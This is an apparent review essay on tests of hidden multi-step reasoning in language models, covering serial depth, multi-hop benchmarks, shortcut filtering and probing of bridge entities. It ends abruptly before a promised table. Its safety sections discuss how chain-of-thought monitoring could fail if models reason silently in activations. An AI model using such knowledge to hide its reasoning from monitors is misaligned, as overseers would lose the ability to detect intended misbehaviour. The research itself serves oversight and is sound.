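# Synthetic tasks with adjustable reasoning depth as tests of hidden multi-step reasoning in language models

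## What it means to reason in hidden steps, and how a test can detect it

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a language model carries out in its internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing the first word of a reply. In externalized reasoning, the model writes its intermediate steps as readable text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. To measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, researchers give it artificial problems with a controlled number of dependent steps, require an immediate answer, and find the number of steps at which its answers start to go wrong. The problems include chains of facts, variable assignments or sums, and routes through graphs. The conclusions that can be drawn from a right or wrong answer depend on how these models compute.

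### The forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, it turns every token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass. A model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares models including Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-2.5-32B, which has 64.

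Within the stack, information moves up to higher layers and across to later positions, never down, so a result that emerges at layer 40 can't go back to layer 10. The model can get around this by writing the result out. Each token it writes joins the input, and the next pass can use it from the bottom layer up. A model that writes a hundred tokens of working runs the stack a hundred times, each time with its earlier results to build on.

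*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) includes the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. Each of these steps is called a hop, and the output of the first is the input to the second. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops. The question's nominal depth, the number of hops its designer put in, is two.

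A model that can write out its steps can output "John Lennon" and look up his wife in a later pass, but one that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon before the layers that store the fact about his wife. If the first fact is stored in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, the model identifies Lennon too late to look up his wife in the same pass. Balesni and colleagues reason that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, and somewhat more often if the model stores some facts in several places.

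An item's nominal depth can overstate its serial depth, which is the number of computations that must happen one after another under the most efficient method of solving the item. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives the example of a question about the birthday of the 17th US president. The question nominally takes two hops, from the number to the man and from the man to the date. But "17th US president" appears so often next to Andrew Johnson's name that a model can treat the phrase as another name for him, which leaves one hop.

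Sums can also be shortened, by doing some of the additions at the same time. Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals, then the last two totals, takes three rounds. A transformer processes many positions at once, so it may well be able to use the three-round method. Labelling the item "seven steps" would therefore overstate how many sequential steps it requires.

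### Why the limit matters, and an attempt to calculate it

Most of the interest in hidden reasoning comes from AI safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. If long reasoning must pass through text, a person or a second model can read it and look for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) stress that this monitoring could stop working if developers change their training methods or adopt architectures that reason in activations.

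Answering two-hop trivia is very different from planning something harmful. Balesni and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a model that can't manage even two silent hops would probably have to write out anything more complicated. This inference is loose, and they themselves suggest that confidence in monitoring may have to come from tests in which a monitor watches an agent at work.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the "must pass through text" argument into a number. They treat the model's computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each do one elementary operation, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of them. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a function f is that of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

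Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of model parameters, because without a size limit a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one point in the computation that people can interpret and the next, where these points are usually the input and output tokens. In a standard transformer, this is the depth of a single forward pass at the model's maximum context length.

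Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The bound is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Text length hardly affects the bounds, since doubling the text adds 8 for the smallest model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published its own version of the measure on its blog in September 2026. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a point as readable only if its tokens got their meanings from training on human-understandable material and nobody has since modified the model to treat them as another kind of data. On this measure, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. In a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it emits a token, the figure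 grows in proportion to the number of loops. In a model that feeds its activations back to itself in place of words, it grows in proportion to the number of silent steps.

The figure of 4,490 is a number of elementary operations, not steps of thought, and a single layer of a toy network with four neurons already uses four of them. The numbers are also upper bounds on the depth of the shallowest circuit, which is itself an upper bound on hidden sequential reasoning. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues built one that works and measured its depth. Their automatic calculator builds a less economical circuit and gives results about 28% higher for the same models. More important, the calculation uses only the architecture, so a Gemma model with random weights would get the same score as the trained one.

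GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, provides some direct evidence of the gap between depth and performance. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it makes limited use of looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of its computation graph within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, found that without reasoning tokens, the length of task at which Astra succeeds half the time was about seven times GPT-4's and four times that of the next best OpenAI model. A twofold change in depth might still matter a good deal, but nobody could have predicted the sevenfold increase from the depth figure alone, so finding out what a model does in one pass requires testing it.

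### What a clean test requires

Kurtulush's results show the pattern that such a test is designed to detect. On GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, Qwen-2.5-32B answered 54.2% correctly without written working when the problem took one calculation, and 7.1% when it took seven or more. With written working, the figures were 97.9% and 92.9%. Accuracy falls much more without written working, which is what a limit on hidden serial work should produce. However, the group with seven or more calculations held only 14 problems, and other factors could also produce this pattern. Longer problems contain more numbers to mix up, and the model may have seen some of the problems before.

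To pin the result on hidden steps, a test has to meet five conditions:

1. The answer depends on every hop.
2. No cheaper method reaches it, so the serial depth really is the nominal depth.
3. The model can neither recall the answer nor guess it.
4. The same model succeeds on the same items when it may write its working. This is the CoT control.
5. In the silent condition the model writes no working anywhere, including in reasoning tokens that the user never sees.

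A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer that skips some of the intended hops. *REALHOP* (2026), a framework for auditing multi-hop questions, lists three: recalling the answer, following a shorter path that the designer overlooked, and relying on a surface cue. It also cautions that noise can make a benchmark harder without making it better at revealing whether the model took the intended hops.

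In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe how training creates such shortcuts. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, but a model that has often seen her name in the same texts as "United States" can answer correctly without identifying the year. It could also say "United States" simply because that is a common answer.

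Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in the training data. One way to check for its effects is to change the details of each problem and keep the structure. Kurtulush did this with GSM-Symbolic, a version of the school problems with new names and numbers, and found that the gap between silent and written accuracy remained in all three models. That is decent evidence that memory does not explain the gap. Llama-3.1-8B lost no accuracy on the new version, but Qwen-2.5-32B lost 9.5 points in the silent condition and only 3.6 with written working, so it may have recalled a few of its correct silent answers from memory.

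A test also has to guard against guessing at the intermediate steps. If a model can guess the bridge entity, it only has to do the last hop. Greenblatt therefore wrote question templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and applied the same rule to intermediate values.

Balesni and colleagues name two kinds of misleading result. A spurious success is a right answer reached without the intended reasoning, and a spurious failure is a wrong answer caused by the test set-up rather than a lack of ability. They encountered the second kind in their own experiments. Models that had learned two invented facts separately could not combine them without writing out the steps, but the same kind of model could often combine one invented fact with one learned in ordinary training. An experimenter who tested only pairs of invented facts might have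 concluded that two-hop reasoning without written steps was impossible.

The CoT control catches the simplest spurious failures, such as those caused by a missing fact about Lennon's wife or a misread question, but it doesn't show that depth was the obstacle. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether strings of up to 101 ones and zeros contained more ones. With reasoning off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the strings grew longer; with reasoning on, the model was almost always right. But counting requires little depth, since adding in pairs takes only seven rounds for 101 digits. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of information that must move through the model in one pass. A task meant to measure depth should therefore keep each step small.

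One control in their experiment also failed. When GPT-5.2 was told to count in its visible reply, with hidden reasoning off, it often refused or gave a wrong total without writing out the count. Anyone relying on that control alone would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

Writing out the steps also gives a model more computation, because it runs another forward pass for each token. Kurtulush concedes that his comparison can't separate the benefit of recording a result from the benefit of more processing. Other experimenters study this question with filler tokens, meaningless text placed before the answer.

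### Keeping the model from writing

The simplest way to keep a model from writing out its reasoning is to ask. Balesni and colleagues told their models to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". Many models write out an explanation anyway, so experimenters often limit the length of the reply. Kurtulush allowed 32 tokens for the school problems. As he points out, a reply of m tokens still takes m forward passes, so the limit prevents a long scratchpad but doesn't confine the model to one pass. The same limit would be nearly useless for a two-hop question, because the model could write the intermediate answer, such as "John Lennon", and still have room for the final one.

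Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the visible reply, need something stronger, and some let the user turn reasoning off. Tomlinson and colleagues set GPT-5.2's reasoning effort to "none" and could read the number of reasoning tokens from a field that OpenAI returns with each reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reported a count, but its reasoning budget could not be set below 128 tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues left Claude out because they found neither an off switch nor a count, although Greenblatt did get immediate answers from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, lists OpenAI's effort settings as running from none to max and Claude's from low to max.

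When a model has no switch for turning off reasoning, experimenters suppress it by other means and then check that it stayed off. MBaert used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and confirmed that Astra used no reasoning tokens on any test. For Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt supplied the opening of the model's reply himself and marked as wrong any response that included reasoning. He admits that the unfamiliar format may lower the score, and that there is a small chance the service relaying the replies dropped the record of some reasoning, which would raise it.

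*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) leaves the model no room to write out its working. Each prompt assigns a language to each of two possibilities. For example, the model should reply in German if 7 + 2 is greater than 3 + 4, and in English if 3 + 4 is greater. An unrelated task follows, such as explaining photosynthesis. The model has written nothing before its first token, so the language of that token shows which sum it computed as greater. The benchmark covers eight kinds of reasoning with 250 items each, and presents every item in both orders, for a total of 4,000. Replies stop after ten tokens. The correct language is never English, the language of the prompt, so the model also has to override its tendency to reply in the prompt's language.

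Among 18 models without a separate reasoning phase, GPT-4.5 scored highest at 74.7%, followed by Grok-2 at 67.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7%. To check whether models were just reacting to the mention of a foreign language, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items in which English was the correct language, and the average rose to 86.5%. They take this as a sign that heuristics don't play a large part, though they acknowledge that they can't rule heuristics out. The control does exclude a habit of switching language whenever the prompt names one, but it is weaker than it looks because a model that ignored the sums and always replied in English would score 100%.

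Hagendorff and Fabi's harder version has a similar flaw. It states a sum with a wrong result and tells the model to reply in English if the result is right and in the other language if it isn't. The stated result is wrong in all 500 items, so a model that always chose the other language would score 100%. Difficulty in this version increases with the size of the numbers, while the number of steps stays the same. Having the model answer through its choice of language prevents written working better than any instruction or length cap does, but these items can't be used to find how many steps a model can reason through silently before it fails.

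## Multi-hop questions over supplied documents

The oldest multi-hop tests give the model a question and a set of short documents in the prompt, and the answer is supposed to depend on facts from at least two of the documents. This format is useful for measuring hidden reasoning because the model needn't have learned the facts beforehand and the designer can change them freely. But researchers made these tests to study reading, and models could often answer without combining facts.

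### Questions that one document can answer

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) built its questions from the links between Wikipedia articles. If the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can serve as a bridge entity, as Thom Yorke does in a question about when Radiohead's singer was born. Paid online workers read a paragraph from each article, wrote questions that needed both, and marked the sentences supporting the answer. Other questions compare two things, such as the ages of two people. The dataset has 112,779 questions. In the standard version, each comes with the two paragraphs that the worker saw and eight distractors, which a search program picked for their similarity to the question.

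The workers never saw the distractors, so they couldn't know whether a question would still require both of their paragraphs among the ten, and often it didn't. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained BERT, an early Google language model, to read each paragraph separately and take the answer from the most promising one. Although it couldn't combine information from different paragraphs, it scored 67.1 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The best system they list scored 69.8. Graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the two key paragraphs missing.

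One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The model is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives the former name, so knowing what type of answer to look for is enough. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 required both hops. Another 35 had distractors too weak to rule out a one-hop answer, 26 contained redundant information, 8 were single-hop questions, and 4 had faulty answers.

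In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested models that scored each sentence separately. The better one picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random choice. They also made a multiple-choice version with ten options, on which a model that never saw the documents got 68.0% and the best model trained on the same format with the documents got 70.0%. The wrong options were random names from the documents, so many of them were probably the wrong type of answer.

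### Closing the one-document route

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) discusses a question that asks where the former employer of Sachin Warrier, an Indian singer, has its headquarters. Warrier's article mentions that he was a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services, and the company's article gives its headquarters as Mumbai. No other document in the prompt mentions a headquarters, so a model can ignore Warrier, search for the word "headquarters" and answer "Mumbai". A distractor that mentions a different company's headquarters can block this shortcut.

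To prevent this, a program copies the company's article and, in the copy, changes Mumbai to Delhi and replaces the company's name with a random title, "Valencia Street Circuit". The prompt then describes two companies with headquarters, and only Warrier's article shows which one the question is about. Mumbai is still the correct answer because nothing links Warrier to the invented company. The program also adds a genuine document containing the random title, because a title that appeared only in the fake article might reveal that the article is fake.

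Jiang and Bansal's baseline model switched its answer from Mumbai to Delhi. On the development set, the data used for testing during research, the share of its answers that matched the reference word for word (exact match) fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. This experiment used four fake documents. With only one, a model that skips the first hop would still have an even chance of choosing correctly.

Training can undo some of the benefit of harder distractors. When Min and colleagues chose distractors likely to mislead their single-paragraph model, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on distractors of the same kind raised it to 60.1, although the model still had no way to connect two paragraphs and so could not have learned the intended reasoning chain.

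To make each hop necessary, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined two existing single-hop questions only if the answer to the first was a named entity mentioned in the second. They kept the result only if no sub-question could be answered without the answer before it, according to the summary of both conditions in *ConRAG* (2026). The dataset has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs that include hard distractors. A single-hop model scored 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets.

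MuSiQue also let researchers compare scores by hop count. Its development set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions. But the sub-questions form six shapes, some of which branch, so a four-hop question doesn't always require four steps in a row.

### Taking memory out of the score

MuSiQue's filters can't stop later models from learning the facts. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, cite an F1 of over 26 for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on MuSiQue questions with no documents at all. To address this, they ask the same questions in two worlds. They take a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and give every named entity an invented name of the same type. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language model writes documents about the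 renamed world, and the pipeline then restores the real names to create a matching second set.

Each world has 6,290 documents containing 161,000 facts, and about 1,200 questions of two to four hops. One asks after whom Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named. The chain runs from Reynolds to Vancouver to George Vancouver. In the renamed world, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, which takes its name from Altheon Metronis. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as a difference between two scores:

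knowledge advantage = score in the real world − score in the renamed world

Without documents, models should score close to zero in the renamed world, so the difference between the two worlds' scores shows what memory achieves alone. Supplying documents raised the scores in both worlds and sometimes narrowed the gap, but didn't remove it. Models therefore benefit from familiar facts even when they can look them up.

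The subtraction works well because the two worlds share their structure, including any flaws. For instance, Altheon Metronis's surname gives away the last hop to anyone who has found the city, and so does George Vancouver's. But the gap doesn't show where memory helped. A model might know the final answer, know only the bridge entity, or find familiar names easier to follow through a long text.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) keeps the real names in the question and changes the facts. For example, a question about who founded the distributor of the film *UHF* would still name the film, but the distributor and founder would be invented. A language model rewrites the supporting MuSiQue paragraphs to match. For each hop, it then writes a false chain that departs from the true one at that hop, using substitutes of the same type as the originals.

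The table gives exact-match percentages for four of the ten models that Yun and colleagues tested. The MuSiQue column gives scores on the original questions, with only their supporting paragraphs supplied.

| Model | MuSiQue | CRiT-QA, all | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 31.1 |
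| GPT-4o | 47.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 36.7 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.7 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 15.5 | 7.4 |

Weighting the average scores for each hop count by the mix of questions in MuSiQue's development set gives the overall scores, which suggests that CRiT-QA covers all 2,417 questions in that set. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-7B, were also tested on the questions without the documents and got none right, so recall can't explain the correct answers.

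A depth limit is only one possible cause of the fall in accuracy with hop count. Questions with more hops also come with more text and more false chains, which offer more wrong endings to choose from. If every chain has its own ending, a model choosing among them at random would be right on a third of the two-hop questions and a fifth of the four-hop ones, so guessing alone would make accuracy fall as hops increase.

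The invented facts also make the test harder without adding a hop. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 59.1% to 50.9% when they replaced the real ones, before Yun and colleagues added any false chains. Some of its errors may therefore come from trouble setting aside what it had learned, which would make them spurious failures in a test of depth. The false chains cost it a further 6.6 points on the figures in the table. (Yun and colleagues' own breakdown puts the final score at 47.7% and this loss at 3.1 points, but 47.7% doesn't fit their results by hop count.)

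A model may still be able to answer from a single document. Yun and colleagues instruct the language model that writes the false chains to use relations that differ in meaning from the true ones. If this applies to the last hop, the model being tested could find the answer by matching the question's last relation. In Jiang and Bansal's example, by contrast, the fake company also has a headquarters, so matching that relation alone would not identify the answer.

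### Removing the evidence for each hop

Instead of looking for shortcuts one by one, a researcher can delete the evidence for a hop and see whether the model still answers correctly. *REALHOP* turns this into a score called the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), which covers only the questions that a model gets right with all the documents present:

BNR = average over those questions of (removals that make the answer wrong ÷ removals tried)

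If a model answers a four-hop question correctly and still gets it right after two of the four removals, that question contributes 0.5. A control removes a similar amount of background text, in case deleting any text would confuse the model.

The audit tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. On 790 MuSiQue questions (430 with two hops, 244 with three and 116 with four), they averaged 87.4% with all the documents and 65.4% with one supporting paragraph missing. In the control condition, they averaged 87.3%. BNR was 27.4%, so nearly three-quarters of correct answers stayed correct without a supposedly necessary paragraph. On 300 HotpotQA questions, BNR was 16.6%. MuSiQue's careful composition helped, but these models could evidently fill most of the gaps from memory or other text.

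*REALHOP* then rebuilds the 790 questions with invented names and adds false chains that differ from the true one in a single relation. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, on display at West Museum. A reader who looks only for a museum finds two, and must work out which relative the question means to choose between them. BNR rose to 94.4%, and the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly when given all the documents. About two thirds of their wrong answers were the endings of the added false chains.

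A smaller experiment on 73 questions tested the changes in stages. BNR averaged 23.3% on the original questions, 57.9% with new names and rewritten evidence, and 91.3% with all the false chains added. With the same changes, the average accuracy of six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from 65.5% to 19.5%, while that of the three newer models fell only from 94.9% to 82.8%. The sample started with 80 questions, but seven were removed because of defects. For example, one asked which county borders Bancroft's county, when several do.

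A high BNR is necessary but not sufficient for a test of hidden reasoning. It shows that the answer depends on the evidence for every hop, but not how the model combined that evidence or whether it did so without writing out the steps. *REALHOP* also splits at least half of the hops in each question into two linked facts. For example, one sentence lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in a catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. Each split adds a link to follow but leaves the official hop count unchanged, so the nominal depth may understate the serial depth.

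### What the hop count measures

The models of 2019 marked a stretch of text as the answer and wrote no reasoning, so their scores were no-CoT scores, but shortcuts make those scores nearly useless as measures of depth. Most scores for current models come from tests that allow written reasoning or don't exclude it. *REALHOP* prompts models to give only the answer to the MuSiQue questions, but this restricts only the visible reply. It also tested 16 models at their highest reasoning effort on a long-document version, with 216 questions and prompts of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 82.6%, and Kimi K2.6 lowest, at 26.1%. Those scores measure search and externalized reasoning. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results on CRiT-QA have a similar problem, because that model always has some room to reason before it replies.

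Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, compare direct answers with written reasoning, but they supply no documents and all their questions have four hops. They built the 967 test questions by extending two-hop MuSiQue questions, and had people check them. Each question has at least one hop that involves mathematics. One question requires finding who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), his country (Ireland), and how many committees of three a group of seven can form (35). The last hop is to name the Irish party founded that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael). Since the committee calculation doesn't depend on the hops about Shaw and his country, the longest chain in this question has three hops.

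Some of the "direct" answers were not direct at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 611 tokens when told to give only the answer. A version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored higher when told to answer directly (75.9%) than when told to think step by step (72.7%), so it was probably reasoning either way. Models with no separate reasoning phase and very short direct answers give a cleaner comparison:

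| Model | Average length of direct answer (tokens) | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, with CoT | Exact match, direct | Exact match, with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 39.5% | 66.9% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11 | 38.5% | 57.4% | 12.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 42.2% | 60.8% | 13.2% | 32.1% |

Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so these models did only moderately better than chance without writing out their reasoning. Much of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the last hop alone. Even given the correct answers to the earlier hops, GPT-4o answered only 49.0% of the final hops correctly without written reasoning. The full questions offer the same four options as their final hops, so the other three hops account for a drop of less than ten points.

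Gu and colleagues also looked at the questions whose four hops a model had each answered correctly on their own. Direct accuracy on these full questions averaged about 60% across models, and written reasoning added 21.9 points. This is closer to a measure of hidden composition, although the average includes the models with long "direct" answers and doesn't correct for guessing. Because every question has four hops, the result can't show how performance changes with depth.

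*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) already has models answer MuSiQue questions directly from the supplied paragraphs, without first splitting the questions into sub-questions. A test of latent reasoning would also have to rule out hidden reasoning tokens and include a chain-of-thought control. Every question should be an unbranched chain set in an invented world, and two-hop and four-hop questions should have the same amount of text and the same number of false endings. Each hop should also be tested separately over the same documents, to reveal cases like *Omanic*'s last hop.

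*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes a useful screening procedure that keeps a question only if a strong language model fails without documents, succeeds with the full chain of evidence, and fails again whenever one piece is missing. The paper also criticises HotpotQA-style questions because their wording spells out the steps to take. That matters for a test of web research, but a test of latent reasoning can spell out the steps because it measures how many the model can carry out, not whether it can find them.

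Two difficulties would remain even then. When the documents come before the question, as in *REALHOP*'s prompts, a model could start linking facts before it knows the question. By joining neighbouring facts in pairs and then joining the pairs, it could collapse a four-hop chain in two rounds, much as it could add numbers in pairs. The other difficulty is that a model might fail because it didn't find a relevant sentence, since twenty paragraphs contain far more information than the few facts in the chain. Cutting each document to one short statement would help, but it would also remove most of what made this a reading test.

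## Two-hop questions about real people and places: the SOCRATES dataset

Without documents in the prompt, a model has to answer from memory. This removes the need to search twenty paragraphs for the relevant sentence, but the experimenter no longer controls the text it learned from. Much of the effort in this kind of test therefore goes into working out what the model could have learned in training.

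In 2022 Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on Compositional Celebrities, a set of two-hop questions about famous people. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall one at a time. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap, the proportion of examples where a model gets both single hops right but the combined question wrong. Newer open models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families have the gap too.

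Models can fail to combine two facts even when the material is very easy. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 well-known chains such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models got all but one of the 120 single-hop questions right, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right in their first phrasing. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

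A failure like this is fairly informative because the model had both facts, but a success is much less informative because the model could have linked the subject directly to the answer without using the bridge. Yang and colleagues found that the subject and answer appear together in one public training corpus for 85.3% of the Compositional Celebrities items.

### How SOCRATES filters out shortcuts

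SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning") is Yang and colleagues' attempt to build a set of questions that models can't answer correctly by using shortcuts. It targets two kinds of shortcut, both possible in their question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. In a subject-object shortcut, the model links her name directly to "United States". In a relation-object shortcut, the model ignores her and guesses "United States" from the wording about hosting the Summer Olympics.

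The first precaution is to choose relations and facts for which the subject and the answer are unlikely to be mentioned together. A text about an actor is likely to mention her country, but unlikely to mention who won a particular prize in the year she was born. Templates then turn each pair of facts into a sentence that stops just before the answer. Each hop also gets its own sentence, so that the experimenter can test the model on each fact separately. Yang and colleagues also removed questions that contain part of the answer, as when a university's name includes the name of its city.

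The next step is a co-occurrence filter, which targets subject-object shortcuts without anyone having to look inside a model. Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents for each item's subject and answer, and dropped the item if the two appeared together. Their Scarlett Johansson example would almost certainly be dropped.

The SOCRATES evaluation checks for relation-object shortcuts by deleting the person from the question and asking again. If a model still answers "United States" after Scarlett Johansson's name is removed, it was probably guessing from the rest of the wording, and the item is excluded for that model. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) had already used this test and a second one that removes the first relation. For the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it discarded the item if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either "The spouse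 of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

The score that comes out of all this is latent composability:

latent composability = items answered correctly without CoT ÷ items where the model knows both single hops and isn't guessing

In the example, the question counts toward a model's score only if the model knows that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics, and fails to answer correctly when her name is missing. The score is the fraction of counted questions that the model answers correctly when they are asked in full. This keeps missing knowledge from being mistaken for a failure to combine facts, but it also means that each model has its own set of questions. A model that knows more obscure facts faces more obscure questions, so small differences between two models' scores don't mean much.

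### An average made of years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models of the GPT-4o generation. GPT-4o had a latent composability of 7.6%, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. So the model had the facts but could rarely combine them without writing out the steps.

Within that average, the best models scored above 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5 or 6% when it was a year. The average is close to the lower figure because 6,975 of the dataset's 7,232 items (96.4%) have a year as the bridge. If the filtering for each model roughly preserves that mix, a perfect score on all 257 other items would add less than four points to the average, so GPT-4o's 7.6% almost entirely reflects its performance on year items. People would have drawn a very different conclusion from a dataset split evenly between countries and years, where a model scoring 80% on countries and 6% on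 years would average 43%.

The imbalance is probably a by-product of the filtering. Texts about people often mention their countries and things associated with those countries, so the co-occurrence filter removes most such questions. The imbalance also means that the most impressive result rests on the least data. Even before the per-model filters, at most 257 questions can have a country as the bridge.

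It isn't settled why countries are so much easier than years. A person's country may be so closely tied to their name that the model retrieves it with almost no extra computation, much as it can treat "17th US president" as another name for Andrew Johnson. The serial depth of a country question would then be closer to one than to two, and the 80% would be weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning than it appears.

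Training exposure to a bridge in two-hop phrases may also matter. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found that models could name a person's friend and recall the friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people, they rarely succeeded when asked for the birthday of that person's friend. The bridge was one of 100,000 individuals, so guessing was very unlikely to work. If a model must see a bridge used in combination before it can use it that way itself, countries have a large advantage, because ordinary text has many phrases like "the capital of her home country" and far fewer in which a person's birth year is used to look something up.

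Yang and colleagues also built a twin dataset without filtering out shortcuts, and scores on it were about three times as high, so most of the apparent hidden reasoning on an unfiltered test could come from shortcuts. But the comparison probably overstates their effect somewhat. People who appear in the same documents as the answer tend to be more famous, and a model may be better at combining facts about famous people even without shortcuts, for example because it has learned those facts more thoroughly. Checking that the model can recall each fact doesn't remove this difference, because barely remembered facts and thoroughly learned ones both pass the check.

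### Finding the bridge inside the model

Filters make a shortcut less likely, but they can't show that the model used the bridge. To check that, researchers look at the model's activations. In one technique, from *Patchscopes* (2024), the experimenter takes the activation at one token and one layer, which is a list of numbers, and inserts it into a second prompt in place of a dummy word. The second prompt consists of short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with the dummy word, which nudges the model to describe what the inserted numbers encode. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the inserted numbers encoded him.

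Yang and colleagues found with Patchscopes that models form a representation of the bridge more often for types of question with higher latent composability. One would expect this correlation across question types if the successes reflect real two-hop reasoning, but it does not show that the bridge representation causes the answer. Yang and colleagues also saw hidden two-hop reasoning emerge during pretraining.

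Biran and colleagues examined the layers in more detail, using 82,020 two-hop queries generated from Wikidata. They compared cases where a model answered correctly with cases where it could recall both facts but still answered incorrectly. In the "Imagine" question, Lennon typically becomes readable in the early layers, at the last token of the phrase that describes him. Information then moves to the final token of the question in the middle layers, and Yoko Ono becomes readable at that token in later layers. They suspected that many failures occurred because the model identified the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, in too late a layer.

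To test this, they used back-patching. They recorded the activations at a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted those activations at an earlier layer, which gave the model another chance to use layers it had already passed. The table shows the results and the average layer at which the bridge first became readable.

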